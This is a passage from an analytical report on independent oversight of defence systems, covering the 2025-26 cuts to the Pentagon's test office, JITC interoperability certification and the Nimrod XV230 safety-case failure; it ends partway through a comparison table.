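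The finding covers the rifle and sight together, so it does not by itself show whether one of them was faulty or whether they failed only in combination. But a soldier needs both to work. POGO also wanted to know whether a squad whose soldiers each carried 140 rounds for the XM7 would fight better than one whose soldiers each carried 210 rounds for the older M4. Testing the rifle or the sight alone could not show that.

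That same month, the office stopped overseeing operational tests of the XM7. It continued to oversee only live-fire testing, which measures how much damage a weapon does or how well it survives being hit. The Army can still run its own operational tests, but it would then judge for itself whether it had corrected the failures.

Full oversight has not always prevented expensive problems. KC-46 tanker crews use a camera system to guide the refueling boom to another aircraft. The system did not perform as intended and needed a substantial redesign, although the test office was fully staffed at the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites this as the kind of problem the office is supposed to prevent.

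### The order of May 2025

Hegseth's order of May 27, 2025 limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The office had seven days to issue layoff notices and end its support contracts. Hegseth put its senior civilians on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to do the Director's job.

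The office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed US missile defense system, may also have prompted the order. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the plans at least partly triggered it. Hegseth did not mention Golden Dome in the order.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published that June, gives the number of authorized civilian posts:

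| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has rebuilt its cyber and space teams fastest. Land warfare, which had the most posts before the order, now has about a quarter as many as it did then.

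Other sources give different starting totals. GAO's briefing slides list 126 authorized civilian posts before the order, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 20 of them were vacant. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 people actually in the office, 82 of them civilians. GAO's table may omit a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies that the office has since abolished, which would explain some of the gap between 89 and 126. Depending on the starting total, the order removed between half and three-quarters of the staff.

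Most of the promised savings had to come from contracts, because cutting the 96 posts would have saved less than $30 million a year even if each had cost $300,000 a year. The office relied on 100 to 200 contract staff, many from federally funded research centers such as the Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE. LaPlante said people who know how to test a complex weapon are not people "you can just grab off the street".

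### How many programs lost oversight

GAO counted every program on the office's oversight list and found 265 in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop of 92. POGO counted only the programs listed for operational testing and found that they fell from 251 in May 2025 to 152 in August, a drop of 99.

The two counts are compatible. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that the office kept several programs on the list for live-fire testing alone, as it did with the rifle. Such programs probably account for the 21 that GAO counted and POGO did not. Breaking Defense wrote that the list had 173 programs in May 2025 and that the office then removed 90, but this appears to be a mistake, since GAO's table gives 173 as the number left after the removals.

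Some of these programs would have left the list anyway. GAO found that the services had finished testing some and canceled or merged others, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office decided that still others no longer needed oversight. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programs for four years before shrinking by a third in one year, so ordinary turnover probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

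### What the remaining staff told GAO

The office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They mentioned gaps in electronic warfare. By GAO's figures, the office had about three programs per authorized civilian post before the order and nearly four in January 2026, even though its list of programs was much shorter by then.

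The officers thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO agreed that the office had less capacity for oversight, but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a problem the office had missed. A year is too short to expect much evidence of this, because many of the affected weapons are still in development. The officers also had an interest in the result, since they were describing cuts to their own office. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes.

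When the office lost its contractors, its action officers lost access to the department's raw test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses manages that data and its contract work had stopped. The office had been legally independent of the weapons buyers for four decades, but it still relied on an outside contract for access to test data. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department should have its own data repository. The office also lost secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

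The order also removed the office's senior deputies. Their rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's, which had helped them when they disagreed with the services. The office gave their duties to action officers, in addition to their existing work.

### Delay, duplication and late testing

Hegseth has argued that the department buys weapons too slowly. In November 2025 he announced that "speed to delivery is now our organizing principle", and said he was willing to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk to troops in combat. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) also found that the department still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget.

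The argument about duplication also has some support. The services already have their own test organizations, and the Pentagon said the order would show greater trust in them. Frank Kendall, who oversaw weapons buying from 2012 to 2017 and later ran the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but "burdensome". He thought its scope had grown and that reducing it might make sense. His criticism deserves some weight because he also called the office an "honest broker" and praised its contract engineers.

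But the office mostly reviews the services' tests instead of repeating them, and a service that wants a weapon is poorly placed to review its own testing. It is also unclear how much of the delay comes from testing. GAO's annual assessment recommends that programs start with more mature technology, which suggests that much of the delay begins well before operational tests. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments found that the testing caused no undue delay or expense, but it does not identify those assessments.

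Critics have a better case when they say operational testing finds problems too late. In fiscal 2013 the office found about 400 cybersecurity vulnerabilities in 33 systems. Michael Gilmore, then the Director, wrote that the programs should have found all of them before operational testing, and about 90 percent during developmental testing, when engineers check a design against its specifications. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* reported the figures.

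A smaller test office would not solve this. The law limits the Director's role in developmental testing to giving advice. That keeps the office from judging its own work, but it also limits its involvement while designs are easiest to change. GAO's earlier report on weapon testing, from December 2025, found that the department's policies for most of its weapons spending largely failed to involve testers early. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. In August 2026 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who co-signed the letter, wrote that the department had not addressed any of them.

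### The reports disappear from the website

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of US defenses. To read the reports, people now need a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the office's Director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal.

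The concern is reasonable in principle, because many harmless facts can reveal a weakness when combined, but it is much less convincing for reports that anyone could have downloaded for years. On August 17, POGO found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still reach them on the public site, and it republished copies.

POGO argues that the removal appears to break two laws. One requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report without restrictions on sharing it. Congress strengthened that rule in 2022, after the office planned to restrict its reports as "controlled unclassified information". The other requires the department to post on a public website the reports it must send to Congress. The office might be able to satisfy the first law by sending Congress an unrestricted report without publishing it, so POGO's case depends mainly on the second.

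Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst who has long criticized Pentagon spending, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already become less useful. Earlier editions showed which weapons were succeeding and which were failing, he said, and recent ones mostly did not. The reports were still one of the two main public sources on how weapons perform. The other is GAO, and in July the Pentagon blocked release of a GAO report on the F-35 because it contained controlled information.

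Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and answer their questions by August 26. At the end of August, Defense News reported that people still needed a military card to access the collection.

### What the law protected

Hegseth's order left the Director's legal powers intact, so a future Secretary who wanted to remove them would have to ask Congress. The same protection helped the office survive an attempt by some members of Congress to abolish it in the fiscal 1996 defense bill.

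The law was much less specific about resources. It required "sufficient" staff but gave no number, so the Secretary could decide that 30 civilians were sufficient. It did not mention the deputies' rank or guarantee the contracts. It also did not specifically require the office to oversee programs on the "middle tier" pathway, which the department uses to develop and field weapons quickly. The Director can choose to add such programs to the oversight list, and in fiscal 2024 Congress provided $10.6 million for more of this oversight. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of about 110 middle-tier programs. Action officers told GAO they worried that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational testing.

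Congress has since filled some of these gaps. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, it required the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's duties, and to fund its contracts with federally funded research centers. It also gave the Director a new duty to make sure testing supports the objectives of the weapons-buying system. Officials who want faster deliveries may be able to use that duty to press for less testing.

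The requirement to request enough money still lets the Secretary judge how much is enough. For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. Congress also asked the office to report within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not reported by May.

The House's defense bill for fiscal 2027 has a section on the Director's deputies, according to the legislation-tracking site BillSponsor. On June 30 the House rejected the rule for debating the bill by 224 votes to 198, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) recorded no further House action by mid-July.

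## The Joint Interoperability Test Command: certifying that military systems work together

The Joint Interoperability Test Command (JITC) checks whether systems that different services bought from different suppliers can exchange information and use it. Its job is narrower than that of the Pentagon's test office and mainly concerns integration defects. JITC belongs to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which set up the certification process in 1992. Poor interoperability had hampered US forces in the 1991 Gulf War, according to GAO's *Joint Military Operations* (1998).

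### From requirements to a certificate

Suppose the Army buys an air defense system that has to receive aircraft positions from Navy ships. JITC's *Interoperability Process Guide* (2023) describes the steps the Army's program office would follow.

The office first writes down what the system must send and receive, over which networks and how quickly. The Joint Staff, which supports the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, decides whether other services or partners depend on these exchanges. If so, it certifies the requirements, and JITC checks that they are testable. Otherwise, the Army does its own evaluation of the system.

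The program office and JITC then agree on a test plan. Conformance tests, which check that the system follows the relevant technical standards, usually take place during development. Later tests connect the system to the other systems it will work with. JITC wants these tests to be as realistic as feasible, with wartime message traffic and the security settings that troops will use. Testers record the software versions on both sides, because another version might behave differently.

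A program can have any test organization run the tests, as long as JITC accepts the data sources and evaluates the results itself. JITC aims to report within 60 days of receiving everything it needs, and a certificate generally lasts four years. If a system misses some requirements, or some haven't been tested, JITC can still certify it with conditions, as long as it expects no critical effect on operations. A condition might bar the Army system from using one network interface while allowing the others. JITC can refuse certification if a fault could critically harm a joint mission, and it can revoke a certificate if such a fault appears later.

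JITC's financial independence is weak. The program office must pay for JITC's work in advance, which gives JITC a reason to keep its tests cheap. Its managerial independence is also limited, because a steering group decides whether a system needs retesting when JITC and the program office disagree. The group's three chairs represent the Joint Staff, the Pentagon's chief information officer and the office that oversees weapons buying. JITC may also have to evaluate the work of its parent agency, DISA, which the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes as the principal integrator of the department's shared network services.

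### Why two conforming products can fail together

JITC's guide describes conforming to a standard as a significant step but "not sufficient to ensure joint interoperability". The problem is illustrated by Link 16, a radio network that aircraft, ships and ground units use to share a picture of the battle. Participants report the aircraft they detect as "tracks", using message formats defined in a military standard.

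In the presentation *Combinatorial Testing Applied to LINK 16 Standards Conformance Testing*, Marine Corps tester McLean (2017) says the Link 16 standard is complicated and sometimes so vague that it leads to "dual interpretations". For example, when a system receives a track from certain participants that have no command role, it discards the track under one interpretation and lets it through under the other.

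Suppose a fighter in this category reports an approaching bomber, and the Navy's developer chose the second interpretation while the Army's developer chose the first. Each system can pass a conformance test written by someone who shares its developer's interpretation, but the ship's crew would see the bomber and the Army's crew would not. Testers could expose the difference by connecting the two systems and sending them this track, but they would have to think of including that case. McLean warned that the number of possible Link 16 tests can be "overwhelming", and that a tester's background in air or ground operations can influence the testing.

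Systems can also produce conflicting results when their messages are correct, because each system processes them differently. For example, a single aircraft can appear as two tracks, according to CNA, a research organization that has worked on data links since the 1980s. AI agents that follow the same communication standard could produce similar conflicts.

A test may expose a fault that the tested system's developer is not responsible for. On one intelligence network, JITC follows data from its source to its final user, including through equipment outside the system under test. If the fault is in that other equipment, JITC does not count it against the tested system. This is fair to the developer, but fixing the fault then depends on an organization that may not have requested or paid for the test.

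### GAO's 1998 review

GAO found that JITC had certified 149 systems in fiscal years 1994 to 1997, and JITC officials said they had "not even begun to scratch the surface". Pentagon lists included about 1,000 command and communications systems that might exchange information, and another 1,176 unclassified intelligence systems. Nobody knew how many of these needed certification, because officials could not tell which were obsolete, stand-alone or used by only one service.

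In 1996 a military board identified 42 command systems as crucial to commanders. By October 1997, JITC had not tested or certified 23 of them, and its officials did not know about 13 of those 23.

JITC had no power to make programs submit their systems. Since 1994 the Pentagon had approved three of nine major information systems for production and fielding without the required certification. In a study completed in 1996, only 12 of 424 acquisition managers and students at the department's management college knew about the interoperability rules. Money was another obstacle, because testing a system also needed the systems it exchanged data with. The services were supposed to supply these for ten data link tests a year, but the Army budgeted for only seven or eight.

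GAO also examined JITC's reports on four joint exercises in 1996 and 1997. They recorded 43 problems that could have cost lives, equipment or supplies, in 15 systems. GAO listed each system's certification status:

| Status | Systems with serious problems | Serious problems |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 3 | 14 |
| Modified but not recertified | 2 | 10 |
| Uncertified | 10 | 19 |
| Total | 15 | 43 |

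Two-thirds of the problems were in systems without an up-to-date certificate. But the Patriot air defense system, which JITC had certified, had eight problems, more than any other system. GAO explained that exercises are less controlled than tests and often link systems by radio instead of cable. Commanders may also use systems in ways the testers did not foresee, or connect them to newer ones. The table leaves out systems that had no problems, so it cannot show whether certification reduced the number of problems.

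In one exercise, a system mislabeled a friendly aircraft as hostile and did not accept the correction, which led to the simulated shooting down of a commercial airliner. GAO attributed this kind of failure, and the vast majority of the 43 problems, to software in individual systems. A single program could therefore often have fixed a problem on its own, but JITC did not generally tell program managers about the problems it saw in exercises. By December 1997 it had contacted only three program managers, and nobody had retested their systems.

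The Pentagon generally agreed with GAO's recommendations, which included setting testing priorities and following up on problems found in exercises. Four years later, GAO found that the department's certification process for telephone switches still lacked effective enforcement. Recent public evidence is less specific. For fiscal 2024, DOT&E reported that many efforts to modernize the department's networks lacked an overall integration process and test strategy, but it did not count systems without certificates.

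### Waivers, interim approvals and network access

Programs have several ways to operate a system without a certificate. DoD's current rules, *Interoperability of Information Technology, Including National Security Systems* (2022), allow the Pentagon's chief information officer to waive certification for an urgent military need, a trial of new technology, or a system for which compliance would cost more than it is worth. JITC makes a recommendation, but the chief information officer decides. A waiver can be permanent.

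An interim certificate allows a system to operate for up to a year while its program works toward full certification. The steering group can extend it if the program is making progress. Some systems bought for urgent needs can connect to a network without any of these approvals.

By 1998, nine of the 13 waivers the Pentagon had granted since May 1994 had expired. JITC had still not tested and certified the systems covered by six of the nine, and two of those waivers had expired more than two years earlier.

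DISA can now enforce the certification requirement more effectively because it controls access to the department's main network. It must not connect a local network, or renew a connection, unless every system on that local network has a certificate, an interim certificate or a waiver. If any system lacks one, DISA refers the case to the steering group, which can still tell DISA to allow the connection. Program managers can't ignore the requirement as easily as they did in the 1990s, but they can ask for an exception.

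DISA also keeps a list of systems operating without any of the three, and the chief information officer sends it to senior officials at least every quarter. The list is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how often programs break the rules.

### When one side changes

A certificate applies to a particular configuration. In Defense One's *Profile* (2008), a JITC official named Stephens said that a system was no longer certified if any element of it or its environment changed. An earlier commander, Colonel Andrew, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that programs should resubmit a system whenever they modified its software.

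The current rules are less strict. A program needs a new certificate before the four years are up only if a change affects how its system works with others. That change can be in another system, so if the Navy updates its ships' software, the Army's air defense system may need recertification even though the Army changed nothing.

The certificate doesn't lapse automatically when the Navy updates its system. The Army's program office has to learn of the update and work out with JITC, the Joint Staff and the affected services whether it matters. The services and the Joint Staff each aim to respond within 30 days, and JITC within another 30. If testing against the Navy's new version is impossible, JITC may issue a certificate with conditions.

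When the Army considers a change harmless, its program office submits a written statement and enough information for JITC to judge the effect independently. JITC can then extend the certificate to the new version, keeping the original expiry date. It can also renew an expiring certificate without new tests if nothing relevant has changed. This saves money, but it relies on program offices to notice and report changes that could lead to delays and testing fees for them.

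Certification can fall far behind the software in use. In 1998, JITC knew of five software versions in service on the Navy's Aegis ship defense system and had certified only the oldest. The program office said there were many more versions.

### The command in 2025 and 2026

DISA had roughly 20,000 people, more than half of them contractors, when its director told Congress that it would lose about 10 percent of its workforce, according to Breaking Defense's *DISA will see 10 percent cut to workforce, agency chief tells lawmakers* (2025). MeriTalk reported that the director later confirmed a loss of about that size. Both figures cover the whole agency, so JITC's share could be larger or smaller.

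A change to the requirements process may affect JITC more. In August 2025, Hegseth and his deputy ordered an end to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which the military used to approve requirements for new weapons. JITC cannot certify a system until the Joint Staff has certified its requirements for exchanging information, and the Joint Staff used the JCIDS manual to do so. A replacement that emphasizes speed took effect on January 15, 2026, according to *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a set of briefing slides. One service official had asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025). It is unclear how the new process handles requirements for exchanging information. If it leaves them vague, JITC will have less to test against.

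DISA has also ended its list of approved communications products, such as telephones and video equipment. Greenwell (2025), in *2025 Forecast To Industry*, gave September 30, 2025 as the closing date and said JITC would finish product tests already in progress by the end of the year. Industry would then do the main testing of each product, and contracts would enforce the requirements from 2026. Government laboratories would continue to test connected military systems.

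This division makes some sense because a manufacturer can test its own product but usually cannot test everyone else's. The risk is that nobody outside the company will question its interpretation of a standard until the product is part of a larger system.

JITC has also gained work. According to DOT&E, US Cyber Command is making it the lead operational tester for the military's joint cyber architecture, a collection of systems used to plan, train for and carry out cyber operations.

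### Can certification keep up with software updates?

The main objection to certifying combinations of systems is that there are too many. GAO counted about 100 major systems involved in defending forces abroad against aircraft and missiles. If each exchanged data with all the others, there would be 4,950 pairs. Most don't, but each system can have several versions. The five versions of Aegis could be paired with about 30 in-service versions of a device that translated and forwarded data link messages, so those two products alone had about 150 possible combinations. JITC officials said they could test at most 200 systems a year. Many programs now release software far more often, and a new release can make a test result out of date within weeks.

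Supporters of continuous testing reply that a shared laboratory can keep the suppliers' current versions connected and rerun automated tests whenever one changes. The Navy built such a laboratory, the Distributed Engineering Plant, by linking real combat systems at sites on land and feeding them simulated radar data. JITC has also adapted its methods for programs that update their software often. It can embed testers in a program, audit the program's testing periodically, or do both. It can also certify one release at a time and use results from the developers' automated tests.

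The reply is convincing for routine updates, since repeating an automated test costs much less than organizing a new one. But occasional realistic exercises are still needed, because automated tests cover only the situations someone has programmed. A shared laboratory also needs every supplier to provide its latest version, and someone has to pay for the equipment on both sides.

The joint cyber architecture shows what can happen without such an arrangement. Its components receive frequent updates on different schedules, and DOT&E reported that nobody ran an operational test of the whole architecture in fiscal 2024 or 2025. Cyber Command is improving the requirements for the whole architecture so that JITC can test it.

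The Army has tried a faster approach. In Operation Jailbreak, it asked defense companies to hack into each other's autonomous systems so that the machines could communicate (Ceder, 2026, *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy*). This could quickly overcome the technical barriers that keep competitors' products from working together, but it would still leave the Link 16 problem, in which two systems receive the same message and treat it differently.

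## The Nimrod safety case: an independent adviser's approval of flawed work

QinetiQ, a British defense technology company, approved a safety study of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft without reading the study's reports. The study was completed in 2005. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer known for aviation cases, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), criticized BAE Systems, which wrote most of the study; the Ministry of Defence team that managed it; and QinetiQ, the independent adviser.

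### A fire in an aircraft that was working as designed

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. The one that exploded, XV230, had refuelled in mid-air. Eleven minutes later, the crew received fire and smoke warnings from a part of the fuselage they could not reach.

Three design changes over two decades had created the hazard:

- In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted a duct that carried hot air for starting the engines.
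- In about 1979, British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that drew hot air through the duct during flight.
- In about 1989, British Aerospace installed permanent equipment for mid-air refueling, which could make a fuel tank overflow.

The overflowing fuel probably escaped through a valve, ran back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped into a bay where the duct was hot enough to ignite it. The valve and the duct were both working as designed, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military flying.

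A single company can create an integration defect like this one if its engineers add a part without considering what their predecessors installed next to it. The defect did not come from a misunderstanding between rival suppliers, since Hawker Siddeley's aircraft business became part of British Aerospace, which later became BAE Systems.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For the Nimrod, one claim might be that a fire in a given bay could not destroy the aircraft. The supporting argument could be that fuel rarely leaks there, nothing in the bay is hot enough to ignite it, and the crew could put out a fire. The evidence would include leak records, temperature measurements and drawings of the fire equipment.

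British regulators have required safety cases for nuclear plants since the 1960s. They extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, described a safety case as how an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". An independent reviewer then has to challenge that demonstration.

The ministry made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems had already started the Nimrod's, which took from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

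The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in the finished safety case that were wrong:

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The bay had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting | It was in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
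| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 |

The people who flew and repaired Nimrods could have corrected much of this. But none of the staff at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed, according to Haddon-Cave's conference talk *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Anyone who wanted to read all of it had to use a particular computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

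### Four in ten hazards left open

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work, which identified and assessed the hazards. It left 40 percent of them "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air duct, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". BAE Systems had therefore listed the danger that later destroyed the aircraft but had not properly assessed it.

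The company presented its work to the ministry and QinetiQ at handover meetings in 2004. The review found that the company gave the misleading impression that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified. For many of these hazards, its reports only vaguely recommended further work.

QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, and its staff asked no intelligent questions at the handovers. The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully either. Haddon-Cave later said the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

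QinetiQ later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. Its task manager either signed or approved the signatures, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*. The review found that QinetiQ's technical assurance manager failed in his job of making sure that the company signed only when appropriate.

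The project team then did the third phase itself, deciding what to do about the remaining hazards. It had given this work to a civilian safety manager who, in Haddon-Cave's judgment, had too little experience and almost no supervision. The team graded H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, the duct had ruptured on another Nimrod. The review called this a missed "wake up call".

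### Money and goodwill

QinetiQ's relationship with the project team was tense, and the company was anxious to stay on good terms and not lose business, according to slides from the IET, a British engineering institution, that summarize the review. This worry within the company is less serious than an instruction to approve bad work, but it could still have discouraged awkward questions.

The ministry was also privatizing QinetiQ during these years. It decided to sell only a minority of the shares at first, according to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007). The ministry was therefore both a customer and an owner of QinetiQ, which gave the company another reason to please it.

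The review found that BAE Systems' chief airworthiness engineer hoped the project would improve his standing and bring the company new business. His priority was to deliver an impressive set of reports on time.

The ministry's logistics organization, meanwhile, was trying to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years. *The Nimrod Review* blamed the savings program for distracting staff from safety. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 managing budgets well had replaced managing airworthiness well as a requirement for promotion.

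When the review came out, BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined". QinetiQ asked for time to study the report and promised to learn from it. Both statements appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The Independent reported that Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth accepted the findings and apologized.

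BAE Systems' statement had some basis on the physical cause. Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could recover it, and the RAF's own investigators thought the fuel was as likely to have come from a leaking coupling as from an overflow. But investigators had little doubt that the duct had ignited the fuel. The statement also did not answer the criticism of the safety case, because H73 was unfinished wherever the fuel came from.

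### How much was due to a lack of independence?

QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems, had its own engineers and had not written the safety case. This gave it the opportunity for technical independence, but its staff could not form their own understanding of a study they had not read.

QinetiQ had little financial independence because the project team was its customer. The team also managed the safety case and produced its final phase, so QinetiQ could not criticize the result without criticizing its client. In the classical form of independent verification, the office that hires the verifier is not directly involved in the work.

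QinetiQ's managerial independence is harder to judge because nobody had settled its role. The IET slides describe it as an adviser in practice and not formally an auditor. An adviser helps a client do a job, while an auditor decides whether the client has done it well enough. The review faulted the project team for not properly appointing anyone to audit the safety case, and QinetiQ for never clarifying its role. The ministry's example contract for an Independent Safety Auditor, in a document from the IET, recommends against the abbreviation "ISA" because it could be mistaken for Independent Safety Adviser.

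QinetiQ left the reports unread mainly through a lack of diligence, which its dependence on the client does not explain. A company that wanted to please its customer could still have read them and raised the open hazards in private, and a fully independent checker could have been just as careless.

Lack of access was probably not the main obstacle either. BAE Systems misled people at the meetings, but its reports showed that the hazards were still open, and a company asked to sign off reports could presumably insist on seeing them. Reading them would have exposed the unfinished work, but might not have exposed the false statements, such as the claim about fire suppression. QinetiQ would have needed to inspect an aircraft or talk to the people at Kinloss to discover those.

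All three organizations also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. NASA managers had taken similar reassurance from the Shuttle's record. The Nimrod's record was worse than this assumption implied, because one crew had earlier had to ditch in the sea after a fire they could not put out. An outside checker is supposed to question such assumptions, but QinetiQ shared this one even though it was separate from BAE Systems.

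QinetiQ's dependence probably mattered most when it had to decide whether to sign. Refusing would have delayed a project that its client wanted to finish, and relations were already strained. If its staff had read the reports, they would have faced a harder choice between their duty and their customer, but they had not, so it is impossible to know what they would have done.

Haddon-Cave was certain that a competent safety case would have saved XV230. This seems likely, because BAE Systems had already identified the hazard and someone only had to assess it properly. But the ministry would also have had to act on the assessment, and it was cutting costs and had not reacted adequately to the ruptured duct.

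Haddon-Cave's own inquiry was less separate from the ministry than QinetiQ was from BAE Systems. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, a commentary for the London Review of Books, points out that the inquiry worked in ministry premises with some ministry staff and had no statutory powers. It still criticized ten people by name, five of them from the ministry, including two four-star officers. Pennington thought this left no doubt about its independence. Haddon-Cave probably had less to lose than a company that hoped for more work from the same client.

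### The Military Aviation Authority

Haddon-Cave recommended that an independent authority regulate the safety of military aircraft. Ainsworth told the House of Commons how the government would set one up, according to the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010 and issued its regulations in August 2011.

The authority regulates every aircraft on the UK military register, and its rules apply to civilian contractors as well as the armed forces. It does not compete for project teams' business, so unlike QinetiQ, it need not fear losing a client. But it is still part of the ministry, and its power to regulate comes from a charter that the Defence Secretary grants to its parent body, the Defence Safety Authority. A Defence Secretary could presumably rewrite that charter without new legislation, whereas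 the Pentagon's test office has a firmer basis in an act of Congress.

The review also recommended changes to safety cases. Haddon-Cave still considered them invaluable, but thought that many argued for a conclusion their writers had already reached. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", stop outsourcing them to industry, and give front-line crews and maintainers a major part in writing them. A senior railway inspector had earlier made a similar criticism at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, calling the use of outside consultants to produce safety cases "completely ineffective".

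These recommendations put the writing of safety cases closer to the people who use the aircraft, and their regulation further from the people who buy and support it. But Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own each Risk Case, which would have made it partly responsible for a document it had to judge. Current rules instead give that responsibility to the people accountable for the risk of operating the aircraft. The name "Risk Case" did not last, and the authority's manual calls the documents safety cases.

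The authority's own audits found that robust safety cases were "poorly defined and, consequently, poorly understood", especially when the ministry was buying new aircraft. Many were stores of evidence with no argument connecting it. The authority commissioned research from Niteworks, a partnership of the ministry, industry and universities, which reported in October 2016. The authority accepted the recommendations, which included giving it a formal role in endorsing safety cases at important stages of a program. Publishing these weaknesses is a sign of candor, but they show that one of the review's main reforms had not taken hold after several years.

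In November 2016 the RAF grounded its Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found electrical wiring problems. The grounding could mean that the inspections worked, or that maintenance had been poor for years. At a 2017 seminar, engineers discussed the Sentry's poor wiring maintenance and its continued use of a type of insulation blanket that had burned in a fatal airliner fire in 1998. Aerossurance wrote that this raised doubts about how much had changed since 2006, but praised the official newly responsible for the Sentry's airworthiness.

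The ministry takes a more favorable view. In September 2026, 20 years after the accident, Defence Equipment & Support's *Remembering Nimrod XV230* described independent scrutiny and professional challenge as part of daily work. Defence Equipment & Support buys and maintains the armed forces' equipment, so it was partly assessing itself. In the statement, Stephen Wilcock, a senior engineering director, said that "significant resource challenges" must not distract staff from safety. A team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had warned about shrinking resources and growing demands in 1998, and Haddon-Cave found that the ministry had not paid enough attention to the warning.

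## What the arrangements have in common, where they differ, and what agent systems would require

The seven arrangements differ most in who pays the checkers and what happens after they find a problem. In the table, the Shuttle row covers 1988 to 1992, the Nimrod row covers the safety study of 2001 to 2005, and the other rows cover recent practice.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What they may see | When they enter | Do they examine interfaces between suppliers? | Can they stop anything? | Are findings public? |
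|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle contractors | The Shuttle program office | Code and proposed changes, within a scope the program sets | When someone proposes a change | Yes | No, but they sit on the board that approves changes | Partly, through outside studies |
| Fairmont facility | NASA, from a separate budget; sometimes the project | Code, documents and tests; less when NASA buys a service | At the requirements | Yes, on Artemis | No | Rarely |
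| Nuclear cross-check | Not the developer; probably the program office | Source code and all data they need | Before certification | Yes | Yes, through the Safety Center | No |
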